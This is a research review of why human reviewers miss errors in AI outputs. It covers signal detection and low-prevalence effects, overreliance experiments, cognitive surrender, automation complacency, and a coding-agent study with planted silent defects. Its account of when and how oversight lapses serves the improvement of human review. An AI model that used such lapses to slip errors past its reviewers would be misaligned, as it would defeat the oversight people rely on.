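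Suppose a reviewer has a *d*′ of 2, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. If half the outputs are wrong, the best criterion is 0 and the reviewer catches 84% of errors. If only 5% are wrong, the best criterion is about 1.5 and the reviewer catches only 32%, despite reading every output just as carefully. The higher criterion still makes sense for the reviewer, because it leads to wrong verdicts on about 4% of outputs, compared with 16% at a criterion of 0. If 5% of outputs are wrong but a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0 again. An organisation that cares much more about misses than its reviewers do should therefore expect the reviewers to let too many errors through, even if checking takes no effort.

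Another possible cause is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, which saves effort. But *Individual differences* summarizes earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which forcing people to respond more slowly did not help. Of seven attempted remedies, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms, which suggests that people became more willing to report a target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* likewise found that early quitting did not explain the effect in dynamic displays.

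Some researchers have mixed rare and common targets in the same search to separate general inattention from expectations about particular targets. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed the rarer target more often and responded to it more slowly. Quitting or losing concentration should affect both targets, so neither explains this difference. Similarly, a reviewer who often finds clumsy code may overlook a rarer security flaw even while reading attentively.

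In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by adding searches with known targets and telling people how they had done. Eye tracking showed that people inspected no more items and kept the same criterion, but looked more readily at things resembling the added targets. The benefit barely extended to other targets. Airports plant threats in baggage screening for a similar purpose. The result suggests that planting errors of one kind may not help reviewers find other kinds.

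Motivation still seems to matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets present in either 10% or 50% of searches, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the prevalence effect. But Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, found a smaller effect in older people, whereas older adults in Westbrook and colleagues' experiments gave up more money to avoid mental effort. A dislike of effort is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

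### From visual targets to AI outputs

A user who approves a long series of similar permission requests is watching for a rare exception, much as Mackworth's observers were. If the share of commands that users block falls over a coding session, they may have adopted a stricter criterion for blocking, begun approving without reading, or seen fewer bad commands. A count of blocked commands cannot distinguish these explanations, but planting bad commands and measuring reading times could help.

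Reading a program or a long argument is less like these experiments. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, or monitoring for rare events, from sustained attention, which requires more active and continuous processing. Close reading is more like sustained attention. The material changes, some of it is interesting, and the reviewer can reread difficult passages. A participant who misses a zero shown for 0.04 seconds cannot look again, so these experiments may exaggerate how much a brief lapse would matter to a careful reader.

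In other ways, the experiments may make the reviewer's job look too easy. Participants knew exactly what to look for, and anyone could recognise it on sight. A reviewer often has to work out what would count as an error, and may read a false step in an argument without noticing the mistake. The targets in the experiments by Robison and colleagues also made up a sixth of all the characters, so participants were regularly reminded that there were targets to find. Someone reviewing an accurate AI system's outputs might go for days without such a reminder.

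## Experiments that vary the effort and the pay for checking AI advice

In the experiments on long watches and visual search, participants looked for targets without first seeing anyone else's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether people check AI outputs less when checking takes more effort or earns them less. Participants were given an AI's answer, and the researchers varied how hard it was to check and how much participants earned for being right.

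Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, only one of which they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and they could accept it or choose another. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback but got none in the main task. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path through the maze as an explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

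Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations took too much effort to use. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, people have no new reason to check. They predicted that overreliance would fall when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, and also when the pay was higher.

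| Study | What varied | People | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50), with or without a highlighted path | 340 | Without a path, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones (3.97; 2.53 to 5.48). The path reduced this on hard mazes (1.74; 0.89 to 2.76), but not clearly on easy ones (0.16; −1.68 to 2.17) or medium ones (0.92; −0.31 to 2.08). |
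| 2 | Path highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of moves | 340, of whom 170 were new | People accepted fewer wrong answers with the highlighted path, on medium mazes (1.63; 0.56 to 2.78) and hard ones (1.63; 0.69 to 2.57). |
| 3 | Highlighted path that stopped at the wall or turned blue beyond it, on hard mazes | 286, of whom 31 were new | With the blue path, nobody accepted a wrong answer. With the path that stopped, people accepted fewer than with no path (3.34; 1.31 to 5.36). |
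| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze, on hard mazes | 114 | People accepted fewer wrong answers for 50 cents (0.93; 0.41 to 1.46). |
| 5 | Pay that people would give up to have an explanation | 76 | Out of 100 credits, they would give up 17 more on medium mazes than on easy ones (5 to 29), and 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one (10 to 28). |

For the first four studies, the table gives each difference and its 95% interval on a statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. The scale appears to be log-odds. If so, the higher bonus in Study 4 cut the odds that a given person would accept a wrong answer by about 60%.

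The paper's total of 731 people is smaller than the sum of the five samples because Studies 2 and 3 reused participants from earlier studies, and the total counts each person once. This reuse also makes the first three studies less independent than they look. If the people who saw highlighted paths in Study 1 were unusually careful, they would have made written paths look worse in Study 2 as well. Study 2 also did not randomly assign people to highlighted or written paths, since all 170 new recruits saw written ones.

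### Less effort or less ability?

In the checking rule, a bigger maze raises the effort of a check and lowers the probability that it detects an error. A highlighted path does the reverse. Studies 1 to 3 therefore can't show whether people checked more often when checking was easier, or checked equally often and found more errors.

Study 4 is better evidence of a choice, because a higher bonus doesn't make a maze easier. Each participant worked for the low bonus in one half of the session and the high bonus in the other. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so a perfect check was worth only about 0.25 cents at the low bonus and 12.5 cents at the high one. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers at the high bonus, so they must have been able to catch some of the errors they accepted at the low bonus of one cent. The main weakness is that each participant saw only about two wrong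 answers at each bonus level.

In Study 3, participants received a flat $4 and no bonus for accuracy, but those who saw the blue path, which made the AI's mistakes obvious, still rejected every wrong answer. That group had only 15 people, with about three wrong answers each, so the true rate of overreliance may be somewhat above zero.

The prediction that the highlighted path would help on medium mazes failed, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested afterwards that these mazes weren't hard enough. They may be right, and the interval includes a substantial benefit, but the cost-benefit account would be more convincing if they had specified beforehand how hard a maze had to be for the path to help. They also expected explanations to matter less for people who enjoy demanding thought, but found no clear sign of this on hard mazes.

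Study 5 used a version of the effort discounting procedure to measure how much participants valued the explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for one with an explanation. On medium mazes, where 100 credits were worth 10 cents, people valued a highlighted path about 2 cents more than a written one. The exact values are doubtful. Under the paper's formula, the number of credits offered with the explanation could rise after someone had just accepted a lower offer, and a person who chose the explanation every time would appear to value it at about 67 credits, when the true figure might be close to 100. The ranking of the explanations should be more reliable, because the same formula applied to all of them.

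The biggest difference from real review is that these explanations always exposed a wrong answer by showing a path through a wall. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no visible fault, so reading it could take effort without making the error easier to find.

### Paying people to answer for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let *A* be the chance that the AI is right and *H* the chance that the person would be right alone. A correct answer earns *G*, a wrong one costs *L*, and working it out takes effort worth *k*. The person does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever:

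*A* ≥ *H* − *k*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose that a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one earns nothing, and the effort of answering independently feels like losing 0.6p. Someone who would be right 80% of the time on their own should then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. If the AI is right less than 80% of the time, this lowers the person's accuracy, even though they have made no mistake in reasoning. A bonus of *k*/*H* for each correct independent answer, here 0.6p/0.8 = 0.75p, would offset the effort and remove this distortion.

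To test the idea, Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted photographs in five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to classify the image themselves, which hid the answer. One group earned 6p for each correct classification. The second earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they had chosen to classify the image themselves. The third earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for classifying images themselves when the AI had low confidence. Each participant could earn at most £1.80, whichever group they were in.

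| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers accepted without trying to solve the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct classifications | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The first row counts every accepted answer, right or wrong, so it measures willingness to do the work rather than overreliance as this report defines it. The bonuses clearly changed that willingness, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally be well within chance for two groups of 60. The same goes for a gain of about seven points on the images where people tend to beat the AI. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives about 15 correct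 images per person in five minutes with that bonus, compared with 16 without a bonus.

Participants offered the fixed bonus also often chose to solve an image and then entered the same answer as the AI. They did this 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches were probably honest, since anyone who solves an image correctly will agree with a correct AI. But some participants admitted that they had chosen to solve images only for the extra money. The bonus depended on pressing a button and being right, and they could do both without thinking. Paying reviewers for opening a file or writing a comment would invite the same behaviour.

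### Effort when the AI is confident

People also seem to save effort where they expect to find fewer errors. Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to each judge 30 statements as true or false. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning $20. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

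Part of that difference may arise because statements with confident AI estimates are also easier for people. A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison because participants saw the AI's estimates for some statements and not for others. Consistent with the checking rule, seeing the estimate saved 7.0 seconds per statement when the estimated chance of truth was above 75%, 4.4 seconds when it was below 25%, and only about a second in between.

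Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort made people's own judgments 2.7 percentage points less accurate on statements the AI rated as likely false, but barely reduced their accuracy overall. The bigger problem was that people gave their own opinions too much weight. Whenever the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. So the same people can put less effort into checking an AI and still trust it too little.

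Agarwal and colleagues use these results to derive a policy for dividing the work between people and the AI. Let *x* be the AI's estimate that a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing that estimate. The AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The policy sends a statement to a person only if *V*(*x*) is at least that large. At an estimate of 50%, for instance, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%, so a person decides. Under this rule, people judge the statements with estimates between 33% and 69%, and the AI decides the rest. The policy also shows people the exact estimate, because the curve of *V* bends upwards, so they do better on average with exact estimates than with one figure for a whole group of statements.

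In the second experiment, this policy produced 74.9% correct verdicts, compared with 72.3% when people judged every statement with the AI's help and 68.9% when they had no help. Hiding the estimates on the statements that went to people made almost no difference (74.7%). Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol (a 2026 model) with web search. The policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but their verdicts would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%.

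The policy avoids lapses on the confident cases by not asking anyone to check them. This is sensible for fact-checking, where one mistake is about as bad as another. It is much riskier when a missed error could be disastrous, because the AI would decide alone even on statements it was only 70% sure about. The designer could give serious errors more weight, but would still need the AI's confidence estimates to be accurate. If those estimates became less accurate after a change in the work, nobody would be checking the cases where the AI was confidently wrong.

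### Making people think first

Another approach is to change the order in which people see things. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are features of an interface that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared at once, with or without a statement of its confidence. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

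- participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it;
- they made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind;
- they waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of choices with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The share of right choices on these meals rose from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI got 49% right on the same meals, so the forcing designs removed less than half of the loss in accuracy. Across all meals, including those where the AI was correct, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs than with the ordinary ones.

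Users found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated these designs slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, though these differences could be due to chance. They did not find the task itself any harder. People who trusted a design more and liked it better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the review tool its reviewers preferred might therefore pick the one that led to the most overreliance.

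These results are compatible with the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Someone who has already chosen an ingredient has done most of the work of a check, so comparing it with the AI's choice takes little extra effort. People who have to wait 30 seconds can't save time by accepting the suggestion at once, so they lose less by thinking about the meal. If this is why waiting helps, it should help less when reviewers can spend those 30 seconds on another queue or on their phones. The design with the button may work simply because people who never ask for a suggestion can't be misled by it.

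### Using AI when it saves little

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in which many people used an AI for tasks they could have done just as easily themselves, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake, and writing a short thank-you message. People who accurately weigh the drawbacks and benefits of using an AI should not do this.

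In the first study, 498 people could ask a chatbot for help with each task. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had said they would prefer to use it on 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. People who used the chatbot finished no faster than those who worked alone and reported slightly more effort (2.11 compared with 1.99 on a seven-point scale). However, people chose when to use it. If they used it on the tasks they found hardest, they could have reported more effort even if the chatbot saved them effort.

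The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,001 people to work alone or with the chatbot. Another 600 people predicted the results.

| Average saving from using AI | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per task | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort, on a seven-point scale | 0.90 points | 0.62 points |

The actual time saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier tasks the chatbot made people about 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt took up much of the time. But the chatbot made the work feel easier. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment with 1,237 people that produced almost the same result, with no overall difference in time and a drop of 0.61 points in effort. Many people may therefore have been giving up a few seconds to spare themselves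 some thinking, which would be reasonable even though they expected to save far more time than they did.

The third study is harder to explain as a reasonable trade. Yu and colleagues had some of their 592 participants do two tasks with the chatbot and others do two tasks alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with it used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The first group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, so using the chatbot had not corrected their beliefs. Their greater use of it could be habit, or a mistaken lesson from experience. A reviewer who never times a careful check could be equally wrong about how long one takes.

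None of the three studies measured checking or varied pay. The researchers also counted a single prompt as using AI, even if the person was only curious or wanted to confirm an answer. The studies show that people misjudge what AI saves them, so it is plausible that they also misjudge how much effort checking takes.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people who adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny are doing something other than saving effort. They call this cognitive surrender, in which the output replaces both intuition and deliberate thought, and the person takes on the AI's judgment as their own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, as when someone deliberately hands a sum to a calculator.

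In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles based on a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Those with access to a chatbot consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, those with access were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

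The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added a payment for each correct answer and feedback after each puzzle. Pay and feedback improved performance and may have weakened the pattern somewhat, but participants still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than they would have done without it. Because the experiment introduced pay and feedback together, it can't separate their effects. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed hard thinking less, or scored lower on a reasoning test were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers.

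This is a problem for the idea that better pay will restore checking, but it doesn't rule out that reviewers choose strategically whether to check. A reviewer who checks every answer but finds only some of the errors will also do worse when the AI is wrong. A bonus can also fail because reviewers misjudge what a check is worth. Suppose that an AI is wrong 40% of the time, a check finds 60% of its errors and feels like losing 15 cents, and the reviewer has $1 at stake. The check is worth 24 cents, so the reviewer should make it. But a reviewer who thinks the AI is wrong only 10% of the time will value the check at 6 cents and skip it. Doubling the stake raises that value to 12 cents, still too little to justify the check. Telling the reviewer the true error rate would be enough, without any extra pay.

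### How to tell misjudgment from surrender

Defenders of the cost-benefit account can therefore reply that people do weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, but misjudge them. This is plausible, given how badly people predicted the time that AI would save, but researchers can test it only if they measure people's estimates of the effort and benefits before seeing who checks.

Researchers could then tell a random half of the participants the true error rate. If beliefs drive lapses, people who had underestimated the rate should check more, and people who had overestimated it should check less. The second prediction is more useful because a warning that only startled people out of surrender would make them check more, whatever they had believed before. If people who had overestimated the rate checked less, that would be hard to explain unless they were weighing the effort of checking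 against its benefit.

Varying pay over a wide enough range could provide another test. In the example, a misinformed reviewer starts checking once the stake passes $2.50, and a researcher who had measured that reviewer's beliefs and checking cost could predict this threshold in advance. If people surrender without weighing anything, whether they check should have little to do with whether the stake is above the predicted threshold. The bonus in Study 4 of the maze experiments changed behaviour, which counts against surrender as a complete explanation, but two levels of pay are too few to locate a threshold.

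The two accounts also differ on whether people know they didn't check the answer. Someone who skips a check to save effort should be able to say so afterwards, and might pay a small fee to have a colleague check the answer. Someone who has adopted the AI's judgment as their own may believe they thought it through. The rise in confidence that Shaw and Nave found fits surrender, but people who knowingly skipped the check because they thought the AI was accurate would also be more confident. To help separate the two, researchers could ask participants how sure they are of the answer and, separately, whether they checked it, then compare their replies with a record of what they opened and read.

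## Experiments that vary the AI's past accuracy and the visibility of its errors

If people check only where they expect to find errors, a long run of good outputs should make them stop. Researchers first looked for this effect in simulated cockpits. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

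After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system noticed far fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Evidently they could see the failures and were not exhausted by half an hour of watching. They missed failures when they had other work to do, as Kurzban and colleagues' opportunity-cost model predicts.

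The effect of constancy is harder to explain. The checking rule depends on the error rate, yet some of the people with a constant system had one that was unreliable the whole time. Perhaps the others never settled on an estimate of the error rate because it kept changing, or each period of frequent errors reminded them to check.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also describe automation bias, in which people overlook problems that a decision aid fails to flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. Neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, as we would expect if lapses depend on the benefit of checking, which training and instructions don't change. But a limit on attention would also explain why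 training fails, and Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role.

### When missing a failure is not complacency

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. Operators with several instruments have to divide their attention, and even the best way of dividing it may leave a reliable instrument unwatched for long periods.

Suppose an automatic system misses one malfunction every 20 minutes on average, and each one stays on display for ten seconds. The chance that one is showing at any moment is about 0.8%. If the operator loses 60 points for missing a malfunction and 1 point on the steering task for each glance, a glance saves only 0.5 points on average. The operator should never look, and will miss every malfunction the system misses. If the operator loses 240 points for missing a malfunction, a glance saves 2 points on average, and the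 operator should look every ten seconds.

To tell complacency from sensible sampling, a study must record where participants look as well as what they detect. It must also establish how often failures occur, how often participants think they occur, how much participants lose by missing one, and how much each glance interferes with their other work. The researchers can then calculate the best schedule for looking and see whether participants look less often than that.

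*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a model of this kind to earlier flight-simulation data. The model's best monitoring schedule is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation did worse than others by this standard, which is evidence against the view that they were sampling sensibly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as their trust grew. The result also depends on the penalties the modellers chose, which may not match what participants cared about.

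### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether professionals make less effort when their AI is more accurate. He hired 181 recruiters from a freelance platform, paying an average of $40.25 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on their maths ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested respondents' maths, so Dell'Acqua knew which choices were correct.

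The recruiters worked with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. Their instructions described their AI's accuracy. They judged four applicants alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each whether they were right. The results come from the other 32 applicants, on whom they got no feedback.

Dell'Acqua's model resembles the checking rule and also implies that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. A recruiter sees how strongly the AI favours an applicant, then either follows it or investigates, which takes effort but always reveals the truth. If a right decision is worth 1 and the effort of investigating subtracts *C*, investigating is worthwhile when the AI's chance of being wrong about that applicant is above *C*. If half the applicants are good and *C* is 0.1, the model's formulas imply that a recruiter with a 75%-accurate AI investigates 80%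 of applicants and gets 1.0% wrong, while one with an 85%-accurate AI investigates 49% and gets 1.6% wrong. With a 99%-accurate AI, mistakes fall to 0.2% because the AI makes few errors to miss.

The table gives the experiment's results, calculated by adding the regression estimates for each kind of AI to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
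| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks to open parts of an application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The evidence for a difference in accuracy is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the gap in the confidence-weighted score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The number of clicks did not clearly differ.

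"Falling asleep" is also a doubtful description, because recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The 75% AI seems instead to have made recruiters unusually careful, and some of that care wore off during the experiment. Compared with having no AI, it added 12.5 seconds per application over the first 16 applications and 7.8 seconds over the last 16, although its effect on accuracy barely changed.

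The agreement figure for the 75%-accurate AI is odd, and there may be a problem with the measure. Recruiters agreed with this AI on only 53% of applicants but were right about 75% of the time. To do both, they would have had to correct about 95% of its mistakes and reject almost a third of its good recommendations. People who were right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have caught so many of its mistakes.

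Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done much better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to about 74%. This undermines the model's assumption that effort reveals the truth. For this task, it may be better to remove the recruiters than to make them more attentive. Recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than recruiters with none, though this too could be chance. Collins quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick that says they did worse. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a postdoctoral fellow, still presents the study as foundational research.

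Collins also objects to the instructions, which described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the worse one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Collins suspects that these words mattered more than the percentages. Recruiters can't have learned much from the eight practice applications, since they would have seen about one error from the better AI and two from the worse one. Stated percentages may also have little effect. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), telling people an AI's accuracy brought their beliefs closer to the truth but did not meaningfully change how they used its recommendations.

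If so, telling reviewers the true error rate may not restore checking, even when their beliefs are wrong. Accuracy comparisons are also harder to interpret because a better AI makes fewer errors, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect again with people labelling images.

### Whether people can see the AI's record

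An AI's past accuracy can affect checking only if people learn of it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless people were told the correct answers. Even over repeated conversations, people did not become more careful with an inaccurate AI when they couldn't see its record.

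Some errors also lower people's opinion of an AI more than others. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that people rated an AI 95 on average when it missed nobody, 66 when it made a plausible miss, and 54 when it made an implausible one. The researchers measured ratings, not checking, but if reviewers react similarly, they would check an AI too little when only its subtle errors remain.

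*Looks Fine to Me* tested what happens when only some errors are obvious. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who mostly said they checked its work when doing so seemed worthwhile. They checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low. One began by examining a system's work, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew about their own lapses and called it a "discipline problem", while a third might not notice them when busy. People therefore seem to skip checks both deliberately, to save effort, and through something closer to cognitive surrender, and the same person may do both at different times.

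### Silent defects in code

In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each wrote six short functions with a coding agent. In each round of three tasks, the agent's first attempt was correct once, contained a silent defect once, and failed visibly once. Participants could hand in a function only after it passed some automatic checks, which they knew covered only basic functionality. Attempts with silent defects passed these checks, while visible failures did not and came with a comment explaining what was wrong.

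One task was to add up each member's charges and refunds. The silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. The table shows what happened in each case.

| Outcome | Cases |
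| --- | --- |
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six cases, then, fit the description of a reviewer who doesn't bother to check. In nine of the 43 unresolved cases, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them, so these were not checking lapses. The 23 cases of general checking are the hardest to interpret. These participants may have been unable to think of a better test, or may have settled for one that took little thought. Under the expected-value theory, they chose a check that took little effort and was unlikely to find the defect, which is reasonable if little depends on the result. One participant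 said afterwards that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve more effort.

Skill also clearly mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The defect itself mattered even more than skill, as participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of the defects in a task about merging overlapping class times. An organisation that tested its reviewers on one kind of planted error could badly misjudge how they would do on another.

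Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks in the second round, but they recognised defects more often. Between the rounds, all participants saw the results for their first three functions. One participant, who had expected to pass all three, suspected "a trap in the questions" after learning otherwise and checked more thoroughly. This supports the idea that people check more after raising their estimate of the error rate. But practice could also explain the improvement, and no group did both rounds without seeing results.

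Participants' confidence gave almost no indication that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on tasks with silent defects barely changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with a new display that listed an agent's assumptions and its task's requirements. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

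These participants also had far more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers have. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, and half of those errors were silent. In a job where one output in a hundred is wrong, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, although they would also have more at stake and know the code better.

### How long renewed scrutiny lasts

Overall, a visible failure did not make people check the next output more carefully, although the researchers had expected it to. Participants fixed 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

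The researchers then divided the later cases by how soon the silent defect followed the visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%) that came directly after the failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between. This suggests that a single correct output is enough to restore misplaced trust, which would be a serious problem for reviewers of an accurate AI. A permutation test that accounted for repeated cases from the same person gave p = 0.046, and the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

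This evidence is still thin. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the adjustment did not account for their skill. If they had fixed one more defect, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, would give a p-value of about 0.14. The paper's counts also seem to differ by one case, since the two groups add up to 13 fixed defects out of 35 (37%), but the overall comparison gives 40%.

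The size of the drop is also suspicious. If a warning makes people more careful and the effect then fades, they should return to about 39%, where they started. Instead they fell to 9%, much worse than people who had not yet had a warning in that round. Perhaps a correct output straight after a failure makes an agent seem repaired, and so more trustworthy than before. Chance, or six weaker programmers, would explain the drop just as well.

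The overall null result also has a weakness. Each participant saw the three kinds of output in the same order in both rounds, so half of the silent defects that came "before" a visible failure were in the second round, after the participant had already dealt with a visible failure in the first and seen the results. A proper test would randomly vary the number of correct outputs between a warning and the next silent defect, use many more people, and include a group that never had a warning.

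### Signals that could warn of a lapse

To notice lapses before errors surface, Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. The programming experiment recorded many possible signals on tasks with silent defects.

| Signal | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
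| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Times the eyes settled on a point, per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Heart and breathing measures | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Time on task looks like the best signal, but people must have spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the defect and testing the repair. Finding the defect may have made them take longer, rather than the reverse. Pauses in typing have the same problem if people spent them waiting for the agent to rewrite the code. Thoroughness ratings do too, since catching a defect gives people good reason to feel thorough.

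The eye-tracking result shows why signals need to be compared within the same person. Overall, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the rate was higher on the task where they succeeded. The overall pattern probably reflected differences between people, and an alarm based on it would have flagged the wrong tasks. Heart and breathing measures mainly showed people's arousal falling during the session.

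Thoroughness ratings are also more useful for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing people. Those 16 people rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. People who gave themselves higher ratings in general did not check more than others. A manager could therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked an output more or less carefully than usual, rather than how confident they are.

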